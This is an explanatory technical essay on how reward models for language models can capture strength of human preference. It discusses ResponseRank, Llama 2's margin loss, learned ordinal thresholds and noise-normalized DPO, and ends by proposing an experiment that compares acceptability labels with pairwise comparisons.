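The true gaps in preference between outputs are known only in simulations, where ResponseRank recovered them better than Bradley–Terry and matched Bradley–Terry's results with only 61–83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit, so the times themselves were helping.

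The researchers also used MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers with four annotators per comparison. They tried three signals of strength and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaging over 30 training runs. Using agreement among the four annotators improved accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. Using stated strength ("slight" or "clear") improved it by 0.6 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Response times did poorly, even though the researchers grouped answers by length. They suggest that the recorded times were misleading because annotators also had to grade the answers and justify their choices.

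Agreement among annotators roughly estimates the share of people who would choose each answer, so the successful version needed several judgements of each pair. RewardBench 2 also tests only which answer scores higher. These results show that information about strength of preference can improve a model's ranking of answers, but not that the gaps between its scores match how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

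### Using stated strength in training

Meta's Llama 2 models made early use of graded preferences. Their reward model's loss was

L = −log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) − m )

with a margin m that, in one version, was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". To reduce the loss to 0.05, the model needs a score gap of about 3 for a negligible preference and 6 for a significant one. Meta chose these margins by hand, so they can't show that one preference is twice as strong as another. It dropped the margin for Llama 3.

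Another approach converts grades into probabilities. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025) gives the example of treating "slightly better" as a 60% preference, and finds that graded labels and ties both help reward models learn. But this conversion confuses how much better people think an output is with how many people prefer it. Nearly everyone prefers the correct spelling of "chlorine", but they may call it only slightly better. A single reward gap can't match both the grade and the share of people who prefer the correct spelling. A 60% label produces a gap of 0.41, which fits the grade but badly underestimates the share.

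In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a model that learns a set of thresholds along with the scores, instead of choosing the numbers by hand. The model predicts a grade by comparing the gap between two answers' scores with these thresholds. If the gap is g and the upper threshold for a grade is ζ, the probability of that grade or a lower one is σ(ζ − g). The seven grades run from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better", so the model learns six thresholds.

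The researchers also tested whether the score gaps of other reward models reflect stated strength. They took three models that had used the grades in simpler ways, kept their scores fixed and fitted thresholds afterwards. They then predicted the grades of 448 new pairs:

| Model | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Loss multiplied by strength | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% |
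| Grades converted to probabilities | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Thresholds learned with the scores | 29.7% | 72.5% |

The first three models were right about as often as random guessing among seven grades would be (14%), even though they had trained on the grades. The way the thresholds were fitted may be partly responsible. If the models' gaps were much larger on pairs they had trained on, thresholds that suited those pairs wouldn't suit new ones. A rank correlation between gaps and grades would have shown whether the models at least put the pairs in the right order.

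Learning the thresholds along with the scores worked much better, though the model still gave the wrong grade 70% of the time on test data. Afsharrad and colleagues also report about 55% exact accuracy on validation data, but the test result is the fairer measure. The size of the gaps between the model's scores is still partly arbitrary. The researchers prove that if the model gets every training grade right, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by any number greater than 1 lowers the loss. They prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds, so the scores' units depend partly on the penalty.

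That makes another of their results hard to interpret. When the new model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap in scores was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. The researchers take this as a sign that the new model's errors are less severe. But dividing every Bradley–Terry score by 8 would have reduced its average gap just as much.

The noise in people's choices can also vary between prompts. Choices show only how large a reward gap is relative to this noise, so if people find legal answers harder to judge than recipes, a comparison model will underestimate how much better one legal answer is than another. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tries to correct for this.

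The paper's method subtracts a margin for stated strength from the gap, then divides by an estimate of the noise for that prompt. Most prompts have only one pair of answers, which isn't enough to estimate the noise, so a small network predicts it from features of the prompt. On 800 prompts, with another reward model as the judge, the best version beat DPO 65.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the same version with constant noise. The researchers caution that their noise estimate may reflect other kinds of error as well as human uncertainty, and win rates can't show whether it does.

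### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared the score gaps of a model trained on acceptability labels with people's choice shares, graded preferences or payments for the same pairs. *WildReward* came close. Its model learned from labels on single outputs, and its score gaps predicted the outcomes of comparisons, but a benchmark's correct answers determined those outcomes. Wang and colleagues compared score gaps with a second judge's agreement, but their models were trained on comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) found that a reward model for robots correlated better with human ratings when it compared two attempts at a task (0.55) than when it scored one at a time (0.42). This result compares two ways of using the model, so it doesn't show which labels are better for training.

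The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could collect four answers to each of 2,000 prompts. One group of annotators would label each of the 8,000 answers acceptable or unacceptable, and another would compare the same answers in 4,000 pairs, so both groups would read the same amount of text. The researchers would then train one reward model on each group's judgments, starting from the same language model. They could train a third on only 400 of the prompts, with five acceptability labels per answer. Comparing it with the first model, which uses the same number of labels, would show whether recording disagreement between annotators is worth having fewer prompts.

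For the test, new groups of people would judge 200 pairs of answers to other prompts. A hundred people would choose between the answers in each pair, which would estimate the share who prefer each answer to within about 10 percentage points. A separate group would grade how much better one answer is than the other.

Trade-off value is harder to measure. Someone who has read both answers already has the better one, so researchers can't sell it to them. Researchers could instead give people $10 and a chatbot to use for a week, and ask for the most they would pay to remove one type of error from it. A computer would draw a price at random, and anyone whose limit was at least that high would pay that price and get the improved chatbot. People would have no reason to misstate their limit, because it affects whether they buy but not what they pay. A cheaper method is to show people two improvements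 and ask which they would rather have. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

The test pairs would have to include cases where a preference is strong in one sense and weak in another, such as the misspelling, the dangerous advice, the two condolence letters and the limerick. In a random sample of pairs, better answers would probably get larger choice shares, higher grades and higher payments together, so a correlation with one of these measures could reflect a correlation with another.

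For choice share, the researchers would fit a single multiplier for each model's gaps on half of the pairs, then check the predicted shares on the other half. For grades, they would calculate the rank correlation between each model's gaps and the grades. For payments, they would check whether a gap of 1 corresponds to the same payment on medical, coding and creative prompts. They would also need to measure how well one half of the participants predicts the other half, since no model could be expected to do much better.

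If people apply a fairly steady threshold, the model trained on acceptability labels should show a small score gap for the misspelling and a large one for the dangerous advice, while the model trained on comparisons should show a large gap for both. Acceptability labels would then predict payments better than comparisons do, but choice shares worse. The limerick would be the harder test, because both models might penalize its missing rhyme as much as the dangerous advice.
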